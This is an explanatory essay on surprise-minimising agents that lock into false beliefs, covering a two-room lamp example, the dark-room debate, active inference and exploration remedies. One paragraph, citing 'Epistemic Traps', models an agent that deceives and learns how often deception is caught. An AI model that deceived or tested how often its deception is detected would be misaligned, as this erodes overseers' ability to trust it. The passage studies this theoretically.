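# Why agents that minimise expected surprise can lock into fixed beliefs, and whether random or game-theoretic exploration prevents it

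## Surprise, entropy and how an agent can stop learning

In economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Some theories describe agents that minimise expected surprise, meaning that they act to keep their observations predictable. An agent can do this by learning how the world works. It can also do it by staying where its predictions already come true, but then it may never see the evidence that would correct a false belief about other places, and that belief continues to keep it away from them.

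Researchers have found this problem, mostly under different names, in neuroscience, economics, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward) and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would be). The usual remedy is some form of exploration. Whether it works depends a good deal on what keeps the belief fixed, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

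### Measuring surprise

If an agent gives an event probability p and the event happens, the agent's surprise is −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, an event with a probability of one in eight carries 3, and an event the agent was sure of carries none. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, point out that this kind of surprise need not involve any conscious experience of surprise. Surprise in this sense also depends on the agent. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, give the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a surprising state and being in water is not.

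Before it acts, an agent can only work out how much surprise to expect. It does this by averaging the surprise of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability it gives each one. This average is the entropy of its prediction. If a lamp is on 90% of the time, "on" carries 0.15 bits of surprise and "off" carries 3.32, so the expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Friston and Ao show that, over a long enough time, entropy equals the average surprise an agent experiences, but their derivation uses the true frequencies with which the agent occupies its states as the probabilities. The difficulty arises because an agent with false beliefs can expect far more surprise from a place than it would find there.

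In the standard account, agents revise their beliefs by Bayesian updating. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. The fair hypothesis now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the two-headed hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Rescaling gives them probabilities of one third and two thirds.

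Information gain is the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about hidden facts, such as whether the coin is fair. It equals the agent's expected surprise minus the average surprise expected by someone who already knew those facts. For the first toss of the doubtful coin, the agent expects 0.81 bits of surprise. Someone who knew the coin would expect 1 bit if it were fair and 0 if it were two-headed, which averages 0.5, so the information gain is 0.31 bits. A coin that everyone knows to be fair gives a full bit of surprise at every toss but no information gain, so an agent can be surprised without learning anything. The legal philosopher Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, draws a similar distinction between events that we merely failed to anticipate and events that make us reconsider our understanding of the world.

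### Changing the belief or changing the observation

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe two ways a brain can improve the fit between its model and its sensory data. It can revise its beliefs, or it can act on the world so that the data come to match them. A person who expects a warm room and finds it cold can stop expecting warmth, or can act by lighting the stove or moving to another room. Their theory, active inference, uses free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise.

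Lighting the stove is reasonable, but actions also determine which observations an agent gets, and only observations that could have contradicted a belief can improve it. An agent that goes only where it predicts with confidence gets no data about other places. Its beliefs about those places are untested beliefs, meaning beliefs about the results of actions it does not take. An agent is in lock-in when its actions no longer produce any evidence that could change its false or untested beliefs.

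### Two rooms and a lamp

At each step, an agent chooses room A or room B and sees whether the lamp there is on. The lamp in A is on 90% of the time. The agent knows this, so its expected surprise there is 0.47 bits and it has nothing left to learn. It has two hypotheses about B. It gives a probability of 0.9 to "flickers", which means the lamp is on with probability 0.5 at each step, and 0.1 to "always on". It therefore predicts that the lamp in B will be on with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.99 bits.

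In truth the lamp in B is always on. B is the most predictable room there could be.

An agent that minimises the expected surprise of the next step chooses A, because its expected surprise is 0.47 for A and 0.99 for B. It learns nothing about B while in A, so it faces the same two numbers at the next step and makes the same choice. Its belief that B flickers stays at 0.9 forever. The agent reasons correctly throughout, but it started with a mistaken, though not absurd, opinion of B, and its own choices prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct that opinion.

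If something sends the agent into B, the odds in favour of "flickers" halve each time the agent finds the lamp on, from 9:1 to 4.5:1 and so on.

| Visits to B, lamp on each time | Probability of "flickers" | Predicted probability of "on" | Expected surprise in B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
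| 5 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

After five visits to B, A still looks slightly better. After six, B has the lower expected surprise, and from then on the agent chooses it without needing a random step. If one step in ten is a random visit to B, six visits take about 60 steps on average. The drawback of exploring is modest here, but if B really did flicker, an agent that never stopped its random visits would face about half a bit of extra surprise on each one, indefinitely, only to confirm what it already believed.

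*Epistemic Traps* (2026) proves the same pattern in a more general setting. The agent can act honestly or deceptively, and its belief about how often deception would be caught can be any rate between a lower and an upper bound. The proof measures how badly a belief fits by its KL divergence from the truth, which is the average extra surprise from predicting with the wrong probabilities. If the agent never deceives, it never observes how often deception is caught, so every belief about the risk fits its experience perfectly and is stable. If it deceives at all, however rarely, the only stable belief is the true rate, or the nearest bound if the true rate lies outside the range.

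More visits would not help if the lamp agent had given "always on" a prior probability of zero. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a probability of zero stays at zero. After twenty visits with the lamp on every time, the agent has seen something to which it gave a probability of about one in a million, and it still predicts a fair flicker for the twenty-first. It has plenty of evidence, but it has ruled out the hypothesis that the evidence supports.

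*Unintended Consequences* (2026), which concerns agents that revise their picture of cause and effect, tries to give such an agent a way out of its fixed beliefs. In the paper, an agent can be aware that its hypotheses may all be wrong without being able to say what would show it. The agent assigns each action a probability of producing something it could not have foreseen, and estimates how valuable such a discovery would be. This gives it a reason to explore, but a weak one, because novelty counts only when the agent expects little from familiar options, so an agent that is comfortable in room A would have little reason to leave.

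### What a visit is worth

The choice between A and B is a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs, and explores when it takes another action for what it may reveal. For the lamp agent, exploring means visiting B, where expected surprise on the first visit is 0.52 bits higher than in A. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) distinguish two readings of the trade-off, using the example of an animal that feeds at flowers. On the classic reading, the animal tries other plants because one of them may have more flowers. On theirs, it has a separate goal of learning the layout of the place, which competes with feeding. The lamp agent would likewise have a good reason to visit B on the classic reading if B might be a better room to live in, and on theirs if it would learn something about B.

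The lamp agent gets stuck largely because its planning horizon is short, not only because it dislikes surprise. Suppose it could plan ahead, with the same beliefs and the same dislike of surprise, and considered the plan "stay in B until the lamp is off once, then go back to A for good". If B flickers, the plan soon ends, at a small loss. If the lamp is always on, the agent avoids nearly half a bit of surprise at every later step. By the agent's own estimate, the plan beats staying in A once it has 31 or more steps ahead of it. *SMiRL* (2019), a reinforcement learning paper on agents that seek familiar states, makes the related point that an action changes both the agent's state and the beliefs by which it will judge later states, so an agent must allow for both to minimise surprise over time.

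Even an agent that plans ahead would need a much stronger reason to visit B if it had less time left, or if it gave "always on" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Adding a simple bonus for information doesn't guarantee a visit either. The first visit to B has an information gain of only 0.09 bits, because most of the surprise the agent expects there is flicker. An agent that looks one step ahead would have to weight information between five and six times as heavily as surprise before it would go there.

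An agent takes an unwarranted action when it deliberately does something that neither its beliefs nor its aim recommend. The term is not a criticism. Entering B is unwarranted for an agent that looks one step ahead, but sensible for one that plans over a hundred steps.

### Habits, fixed beliefs and false beliefs

The agent's daily return to room A does not show that something has gone wrong. If the lamp in B does flicker, the agent has the same belief and behaves the same way, and A is the right place to be. The essay *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error* goes further, arguing that almost any learning agent, whatever it values, will seem to seek predictability once it has learned its environment well, because it repeats the actions it has found to work. For example, someone who likes variety may still eat the same dinner every week because they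 know only one good restaurant.

A habit is something an agent does routinely, a fixed belief is one that has stopped responding to evidence or stopped receiving any, and a false belief is one that does not match the world. Any of them can occur without the others. An agent may know that B is better and still go to A out of habit. It may hold a fixed belief that is true, or a false belief that it would start to revise after a short time in B. An observer can tell these cases apart by putting the agent in B for a while and checking whether its predictions change, but not by watching its choices alone.

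Delacroix also treats habit and certainty as separate obstacles to being surprised, but adds that habits make surprise possible, since someone without settled expectations could never have them upset. On certainty, she reports that Bayesian learning methods become less uncertain about the model with every observation, however surprising, until their uncertainty is close to zero and they can hardly be surprised at all. This is true of some common Bayesian learners. For example, when a learner estimates a fixed quantity by averaging, the thousand-and-first reading moves the estimate by only about a thousandth of the difference between them, so the learner adapts very slowly if the quantity has just changed. Other Bayesian learners can become less certain after an observation. The table shows that the lamp agent's certainty falls over its first three visits to B and then rises.

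### Four remedies

Information seeking means choosing actions partly for their information gain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents that learn alongside one another, notes that Bayesian agents with broad enough beliefs already seek information whenever they expect it to improve later rewards. The paper adds that this often fails to overcome a firm belief that the untried action would be catastrophic.

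Random exploration means choosing some actions by chance, either uniformly or in proportion to the agent's uncertainty. The LessWrong post *stuck exploration* uses a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker to show one advantage of chance over a resolution to try something new. A driver who predicts people perfectly will take a stranded traveller to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. The traveller faces this situation repeatedly and resolves, as an experiment, not to pay the next time it reaches town. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert, so the experiment never happens and the resolution stands forever. The post's solution is to let a pseudo-random function of the time decide when to experiment, so that the resolution lapses. Even then, the traveller may not understand its situation, since it will notice only that it pays whenever it is in town.

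In game-theoretic exploration, an agent explores because it is playing a game against an opponent, which can be another player, a worst-case world or a second policy of its own. An agent whose pursuer knows its routines cannot safely stay in A at every step, and it will learn about B while it hides there.

Recalibration means lowering or resetting one's confidence so that new evidence counts for more. Gerstner, a computational neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, and his co-authors propose a measure of surprise that accounts for how committed the learner is to its belief, and they use it to adjust the balance between new and old information. Recalibration only partly solves the lamp agent's problem. Suppose the agent drops its confidence in "flickers" from 0.9 to 0.5. Room B now has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits, still well above room A's 0.47, so the agent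 stays in room A. Three visits to room B would now be enough to make it prefer room B, instead of six, but it still needs a reason to make the first visit.

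## The dark room: a thought experiment about avoiding surprise

The lamp agent settles in room A because it can predict the lamp there fairly well. It would do better in a room where the lamp never comes on, because it could predict that lamp perfectly. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses what this means for living things. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the main proponent of the free energy principle, which holds that every organism acts to keep its free energy, and with it its surprise, low. Critics object that an animal following this principle ought to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Real animals play and explore, and most would starve if they stayed there.

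The paper is written as a conversation, in which Thornton speaks as an information theorist and presses the objection. He imagines turning up for a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He can make this less surprising by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. The surprise therefore depends on the interpretation he applies, and the theory has to explain where interpretations come from. If a theorist is free to attribute any interpretation to a creature, the principle becomes true by definition. If creatures have no interpretation and only register how often each sensation occurs, their best policy is to shut out sensation and sit in the dark.

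### The answer from built-in expectations

Friston replies that the puzzle comes from confusing two quantities. The entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), is low in a dark room whoever is inside. Organisms instead minimise H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations to a creature with a particular model, m. The model includes the creature's body and inherited wiring as well as anything it has learned. Evolution shaped these models in a changing world, so most animals expect food, light and movement. They find the dark room surprising and leave. Friston counts cave-dwelling animals in his favour, because their models fit the dark.

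In the lamp example, suppose an agent has a built-in expectation of seeing a lit lamp 90% of the time, and knows that the lamp in the dark room is always off. Its prediction for that room has zero entropy. But measured against the built-in expectation, each look at the unlit lamp carries 3.32 bits of surprise, compared with an average of 0.47 bits in room A, so the agent leaves for A. This agent has two sets of probabilities. One describes what it thinks it will find in each room, and the other works like a preference, describing what a creature of its kind normally finds.

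Friston's answer works only if the built-in expectation is a fixed belief that no amount of time in the dark can change. Suppose the agent instead treated it as an ordinary estimate, about as firm as if it had seen nine lit lamps and one unlit one. After nine looks at the dead lamp, it would expect darkness slightly more often than light, and the dark room would then score better than A. The fixed belief is useful to the creature because it keeps it fed.

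### Three problems under one name

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) argues that the dark room puzzle combines three separate problems. The "negative problem" is why creatures do not avoid stimulation altogether. The "positive problem" is whether a creature that only avoids surprise would ever play, explore or seize an unexpected opportunity. The "triviality problem" is whether the theory, after answering the other two, still makes any claim that could be wrong.

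Built-in expectations deal with the negative problem but do less for the positive one, which Sims illustrates with an example from Gershman and Daw. Someone who has been poor all her life would find sudden wealth very surprising, so minimising surprise seems to require her to refuse a winning lottery ticket. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation, of being fed and having resources, outweighs her experience of poverty. This is plausible, but if people did refuse winning tickets, a theorist could probably have explained that too by naming a different deep expectation.

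Sims also asks where the deep expectations come from. An animal cannot learn them from its surroundings alone, because different species share the same surroundings and expect different things. If they are inherited beliefs stored in the brain, it is unclear why they don't change when they turn out wrong. Sims proposes extending the free energy principle to bodies and to evolution, so that a chemical process can count as an expectation. Some bacteria, for example, have an internal clock that separates daytime photosynthesis from a chemically incompatible night-time process, and light at the wrong hour resets the clock. On this reading, the clock's default rhythm is an inherited expectation and the reset is a correction. Sims accepts that a theory this broad may have little empirical content.

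### The objection that it explains anything

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) treats triviality as the main issue for predictive processing. This family of theories holds that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. Sun and Firestone first reject the obvious reply that hunger would drive a person out of the room. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. To explain why the person leaves, the theory has to assume that they expect to be fed.

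Sun and Firestone accept that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would get a creature out of the room, but they object that such predictions can be used to explain any other behaviour too. People could be said to dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and to give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare these explanations with the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that explanations like Skinner's are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-predictions.

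They also raise a difficulty about action. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can either make the prediction true by drinking or drop it. If the theory treats the prediction as fixed, she has to drink. Yet people go without water when it is unsafe or during a religious fast. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a list of what people do.

The objection is strong when a theorist infers an expectation from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but much weaker when there is independent evidence for the expectation. For example, physiologists can establish that the human body regulates its temperature around 37°C without observing whether people leave dark rooms.

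### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that a brain's predictions have to be biased towards good outcomes. The body keeps predicting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and the gap between the predicted and sensed levels drives the search for food. How strongly a prediction drives action depends on its precision, which is the confidence the brain gives it. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Other predictions gain it through repetition, as habits do, from parents and peers, or when a person reduces errors faster than expected. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily has higher precision than hunger signals.

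Precision can also fall. When a child who sees herself as a maths whiz discovers that she isn't that good, she revises her view of herself, and what had been a goal becomes an ordinary belief. This answers part of the objection about fasting, because predictions need not be impossible to revise if they resist evidence to different degrees and those degrees change for reasons that one can study.

The reply defends the theory less well against the charge of triviality. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that once a theorist specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything the organism does must follow from minimising long-term error. That would be a real test, but their letter doesn't apply it to any disputed behaviour. If the only evidence that the striker's commitment has high precision is that she isn't eating, the explanation is still circular.

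Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), imagine a version of the room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, which meets every bodily need. They doubt that anyone would stay there either. People might leave because they optimistically predict hikes and evenings with friends, but the natural explanation of why those predictions are optimistic is that people want them to come true. An ascetic, who wants different things, might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that appealing to optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

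In their best example, someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions drove people to fulfil them, hers should make her drink more. A defender of the theory could say that this prediction lacks the kind of precision that produces action. That may be right, but precision would then play the role that desire plays in ordinary psychology.

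Van de Cruys and colleagues take from William James the point that people often get the evidence on whether a belief is true only after they have adopted it. This is the most useful part of the reply for the problem of lock-in. Someone who overrates her chances tries and learns the truth, while someone who underrates them may never try. Optimism therefore leads people to test their false hopes much more reliably than their false fears, and the lamp agent's mistake about room B is a false fear.

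### Curiosity over a long future

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), give a different reply. Leaving the room increases prediction error at first, but what the creature learns outside reduces it later. A creature that minimises error over the long term therefore has to be curious now. Active inference formalises this with expected free energy, a score for plans that includes a reward for information gain.

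This shows that a dislike of surprise does not by itself make a creature stay in a dark room. The lamp agent with 31 or more steps left had the same kind of reason to try room B. Sun and Firestone agree, but object that Seth and colleagues never say how long a future they mean. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and what a creature should do differs in each case. Sun and Firestone also doubt that curiosity explains why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes a long-postponed trip. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

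A further limit, more important for lock-in, is that an agent can only pursue information it expects to gain, and it forms that expectation from its current beliefs. If the lamp agent were completely certain that the lamp in B flickers, it would expect to learn nothing there, however far ahead it planned. Seth and colleagues give a creature a reason to investigate what it knows it doesn't know, but not to check a belief it is confidently wrong about.

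### Play and the pleasure of getting better

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, consider the dark room a solved problem, because a living body expects to stay warm and fed. They think the real puzzle is why creatures look for novelty and enjoy it. They propose that creatures are sensitive to how fast their prediction errors are falling. It feels good when errors fall faster than expected and bad when they fall more slowly. On this account, the most attractive activities are slightly too hard. Music, for example, bores a listener who has nothing left to learn from it or who can't make sense of it.

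They cite research in which infants looked longest at things that were neither very simple nor very complex, and rats spent time in parts of a maze with decoration slightly more complex than they were used to. These findings fit the proposal, but other mechanisms could also produce a preference for moderate novelty. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues more generally that even a precise mathematical description of a phenomenon does not show that one has found its mechanism.

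This account helps the lamp agent more than the earlier ones, because boredom with A could make it leave even if it had no favourable opinion of B. But Kiverstein and colleagues measure progress against what the agent expects, and an agent that has come to expect no progress in A would not be disappointed. They recognise the related danger that agents insensitive to how well they are doing become overconfident, overlook changes and are more likely to get stuck. In a footnote they suggest, without offering data, that this may partly explain why people respond to political uncertainty by returning to familiar certainties.

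### Whether the principle predicts anything

Seth and colleagues answer the charge that the free energy principle is trivial by calling it a framework, which scientists use to generate testable hypotheses but do not test directly. Friston had already gone further in the dialogue, where he wrote that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", called the tautology deliberate and compared it with the one in natural selection. He also claimed that, under the principle, every environment has a single best inhabitant. Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, objected that a wood has many inhabitants, each adapted in its own way. Friston answered that one could rank them by average surprise if one could measure their sensations.

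Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, concludes that such a principle can't imply anything specific about behaviour. To test a claim that it implies organisms do a certain thing, Byrnes suggests trying to imagine a very simple organism that keeps itself intact without doing it. For instance, an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings wouldn't need to learn about them. The principle would still apply to it, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn.

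Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, agrees that the principle is mathematics and defends it as useful. He attributes the substantive claims to active inference, a theory he considers inspired by the principle but not derived from it. As evidence he cites DishBrain, in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They reported signs of learning within five minutes, which they did not see in control conditions. Leventov thinks the result is hard to explain without these ideas, but grants that it should be possible.

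The two disagree more about the principle's usefulness than about its logic. DishBrain may support a particular model of how neurons respond to feedback, because the results could have contradicted it, but it can't support a principle that would have held whatever the neurons did. Byrnes seems right that whether a creature leaves the dark room, and what it does next, depends on assumptions that a theorist adds to the principle, such as what the creature expects, how far ahead it plans and how much it values information.

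### Leaving a room and testing a belief

Thornton's example in the dialogue shows that those added assumptions may do little about false beliefs. He imagines camera robots at a football ground where a pink elephant is standing on the pitch. The robots all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. One believes that surfaces without texture are improbable, so the plain pink patch in its image surprises it. It explores the stadium at random until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which is the least surprising sight its model allows. Another robot understands football, objects and social norms much as people do. It recognises the elephant, finds it extremely surprising and flees in search of somewhere more predictable.

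Thornton uses the robots to show that "reduce surprise" is compatible with almost any behaviour. The examples also show that neither exploration nor a rich set of expectations guarantees learning. The first robot moves at random, but only until it finds a sight that fits its odd belief about texture. The second has the best model of the world, but it runs away from the one thing its model failed to predict.

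The agent that expects light can make the same kind of mistake. It has left the dark room for A, where its average surprise is 0.47 bits. Its beliefs about B have not changed, so it predicts that the lamp there will be on 55% of the time. Because it expects light, it calculates that its average surprise in B would be 1.58 bits, so it stays in A and learns nothing about B. The lamp in B is actually always on, and the agent's surprise there would be only 0.15 bits per step.

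The built-in expectation means this agent needs a stronger incentive to visit B. The difference between the two rooms was 0.52 bits for the original lamp agent and is 1.11 for this one. If it looks only one step ahead, it would have to weight information about twelve times as heavily as surprise before it visited B, roughly double the weight the original needed. Six visits would still be enough to change its preference, but it doesn't make the first one, because the same expectation that drove it out of the dark makes a lamp that might flicker look worse.

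## Active inference agents and the claim that curiosity comes built in

The agent that expects light stays in room A because it expects a visit to B to be unpleasant and provide little information. Supporters of active inference argue that their agents need no added incentive to make such visits, because the score they use to choose actions already rewards information. The score does so by definition, but it is less clear that this reward follows from minimising surprise, and it may be too small to correct a false belief.

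### Free energy

To compute its surprise at an observation, an agent needs the observation's total probability, which means adding up the contributions of every hidden cause that could have produced it. There are usually far too many causes for that. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. The agent holds an approximate belief Q about the hidden causes x, and a model P that gives the joint probability of causes and observations o. Its free energy is

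F = E[log Q(x) − log P(o, x)]

where E is the average over the agent's belief. A little algebra turns this into

F = D_KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x | o)] − log P(o)

The last term is the surprise. The other is the KL divergence between the agent's belief and the belief that exact Bayesian updating would produce. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief matches the exact Bayesian one.

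Suppose the lamp agent visits B and finds the lamp on. It gave this a probability of 0.55, so its surprise is 0.86 bits. If it lowers its belief in "flickers" from 0.90 to 0.82, as Bayesian updating requires, its free energy is also 0.86 bits. If it leaves its belief unchanged, its free energy is slightly higher, at 0.90 bits. An agent that minimises free energy after an observation therefore learns from it.

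Free energy can also be written as the surprise that remains given the causes the agent now believes in, plus the size of the change from its old belief. For the agent that updates, these are 0.82 and 0.04 bits. Researchers call the second quantity complexity. It limits how far beliefs shift, because a change that doesn't improve the agent's account of the data raises free energy.

### Expected free energy

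An agent that is still choosing an action has no observation to work with. Active inference agents therefore score each action by its expected free energy, which averages over the observations the action might produce. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, separate it into two parts. In slightly simpler notation, the score is

G = −E[log C(o)] − E[D_KL[Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x)]]

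Here C(o) expresses the agent's preference as a probability for each outcome. The first term is the average surprise of the predicted outcomes under that preference, which is how the agent that expects light judged the dark room. The second term is the information gain, or how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs. This term is subtracted, so expected information lowers an action's score, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest score.

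*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) further divides information gain into gain about hidden states and gain about the parameters of the agent's model. Lifting a cup to see whether the coin under it shows heads gives information about a hidden state. Tossing a coin many times to find out whether it is fair gives information about a parameter, a lasting feature of how the world works. Once the agent knows a parameter, it has nothing more to learn about it, but the coin under the cup can be different every time. The lamp agent is wrong about a parameter, namely how often the lamp at B is on.

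### Scoring the two rooms

The lamp agent observes the lamp directly. If its score included information gain about states, all of its uncertainty about the lamp's next state would count as information, and the agent would favour flicker for its own sake. Tschantz and colleagues leave this term out of their simulation, in which the agents also observe the state directly, and the scores here omit it too. The information gain is therefore zero for A and 0.09 bits for B.

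Suppose first that the agent has no preferences, so C gives "on" and "off" a probability of 0.5 each. Every outcome then adds 1 bit to the score. A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.00 − 0.09 = 0.91, so the agent visits B and keeps returning as long as it has something left to learn there.

If the agent has the earlier preference for light, which gives "on" a probability of 0.9, A scores 0.47. The information gain lowers B's score only from 1.58 to 1.49, so the agent stays in A.

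A much milder preference would also keep the agent in A. With these beliefs, it stays there whenever its preferences give "on" a probability above about 0.55. The score always includes curiosity, but curiosity prevents lock-in only when it outweighs preference.

### Whether curiosity follows from avoiding surprise

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the free energy principle. If everything about a creature works to keep its free energy low, its choice of plans must do so too. It can then consistently believe only that it will choose plans with low free energy in the future. Because it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over them. On this argument, the resulting formula already includes a reward for information, whereas many reinforcement learning designs add a curiosity bonus by hand.

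Millidge and colleagues argue that averaging free energy over the future does not give expected free energy. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since Millidge also co-wrote the reply to Sun and Firestone that appealed to curiosity over a long future. They want any future version of free energy to keep two useful properties of the original. Minimising it should bring the agent's belief closer to the exact one, and it should never be lower than the surprise it stands in for. Extending the original formula forward in time gives a quantity with both properties, which they call the free energy of the future. Like the original, it has a complexity term, which here measures the expected size of a future change in belief. This is the information gain, and it has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises the free energy of the future tries to get what it prefers while learning as little as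 possible.

The original lamp agent had no preferences and simply minimised expected surprise. It expected 0.99 bits of surprise in B, 0.90 from flicker and 0.09 from information gain, and both counted against B. A third room with the same flicker but nothing to learn would have had an expected surprise of 0.90 bits, so the agent would have chosen it over B.

Expected free energy subtracts information gain from expected surprise. As long as the agent's inference is accurate, expected free energy is lower than expected surprise, and the agent can reduce it further by seeking information, even if expected surprise stays the same. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. They conclude that the curiosity comes from how the formula was constructed. They object only to the claim that the free energy principle requires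 this formula, not to its use.

They propose their own quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred joint distributions over hidden causes and observations. It contains the same reward for information, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can use one quantity for both perceiving and planning. The agent needs two models, an accurate one for its predictions and a biased one for its preferences.

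The proposal also has a term that rewards outcomes that would stay uncertain even if the agent knew their causes. Millidge and colleagues count this as extra exploration, but it has a drawback for the lamp agent, because it credits B with 0.90 bits for flicker that the agent can learn nothing from.

| Score the agent minimises | Room A (bits) | Room B (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, no preferences | 0.47 | 0.99 | A |
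| Expected free energy, no preferences | 1.00 | 0.91 | B |
| Expected free energy, prefers "on" at 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.49 | A |
| Free energy of the future, same preference | 0.47 | 1.58 | A |
| Free energy of the expected future, same preference | 0.00 | 0.59 | A |

An agent with this preference stays in room A under all three scores, though how much worse room B looks depends on the formula.

Da Costa and colleagues defend expected free energy from a different starting point. As Millidge and colleagues describe it, the argument treats an agent as a physical system that has settled into a steady pattern of states, and derives expected free energy as a special case of a Gibbs free energy, a quantity modelled on one from thermodynamics. Millidge and colleagues reply that this still leaves the need to explain why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy. They concede that their analysis covers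 only models with discrete time steps, and that there might be a justification in continuous time, where the free energy principle began. Even if the defence succeeds, it may offer little reassurance about lock-in, since an agent that stays in room A forever has also settled into a steady pattern.

However, the free energy of the future discourages exploration partly because the standard mathematics treats each future step separately, so the agent never considers that what it learns now could improve its later choices. Millidge and colleagues suspect that the best form of exploration will come from models that connect the steps and include learning. The lamp agent that could plan 31 steps ahead supports this, since it went to B without any bonus for information. Avoiding surprise can therefore produce curiosity, but only in an agent that takes its own future learning into account.

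### A bacterium that tumbles forever

Tschantz and colleagues tested how the information term affects agents that have to learn. Their simulated agents imitate the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by alternating between "runs", in which it swims straight ahead, and "tumbles", in which it turns to face a random direction. At each step an agent senses only whether it is facing towards or away from a chemical source, and it has a built-in preference for facing towards the source. It starts with random beliefs about what running and tumbling do, and looks only one step ahead. The simulation is not meant as a realistic account of bacteria.

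The experiment compared four ways of choosing actions during learning:

- Goal-directed agents chose the action they expected to leave them facing the source.
- Information-seeking agents chose the action they expected to teach them most about the effects of running and tumbling.
- Active inference agents minimised expected free energy, which combines the two aims.
- Random agents chose by chance.

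After learning, each agent started 400 units from the source and had 1,000 steps to approach it. All agents used expected free energy during this test and none could learn further, so any difference came from what they had learned before. For each method and length of training, the results are averages over 300 learned models.

Active inference agents needed the least training to find the source and consistently finished close to it. Information-seeking and random agents also improved with training, but goal-directed agents barely did, however long they trained.

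Tschantz and colleagues also let the agents learn for 4,000 steps, then tested whether each could move at least 50 units closer to the source. 36% of the goal-directed agents failed, but none in the other three groups did. Extending the training to 10,000 steps made no difference.

One of the failed agents tumbled continually. It believed that when it was facing the source, tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing that way. In fact, running straight ahead almost always keeps the source in front. The agent preferred to face the source, so it tumbled, and it never ran often enough to correct the belief. Tschantz and colleagues call this a bad bootstrap, in which early errors lead an agent to choose actions whose results can't correct those errors. It is the same kind of lock-in as the lamp agent's, except that this agent's false belief came from a random starting point.

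Goal-directed agents had the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of their own actions. An agent that judged its beliefs by those errors would have had no sign that its model was inaccurate. Active inference agents also had less accurate models overall than the information-seeking and random agents, but their models were the most accurate about running towards the source, which is what they needed. Tschantz and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent with limited experience shouldn't use it to learn facts it will never need. They acknowledge that a broader model might serve better if the task changed.

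### How the bacterium escapes

Tschantz and colleagues then let one of the failed models control an active inference agent. The agent kept tumbling for about 900 steps, and as it learned more about tumbling, it could expect less new information from it. The score for running stayed the same because the agent wasn't running. Eventually tumbling scored worse than running, so the agent ran and soon discovered that running kept it facing the source.

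The agent tried running only because it had little left to learn from tumbling. This is close to the boredom that Kiverstein and colleagues describe, and it worked because the expected information from running was larger than the agent's mistaken preference for tumbling. The lamp agent with a preference for light can't escape this way. It already knows everything about A, so A's information value is zero and can't fall further, and B still looks worse by 1.02 bits.

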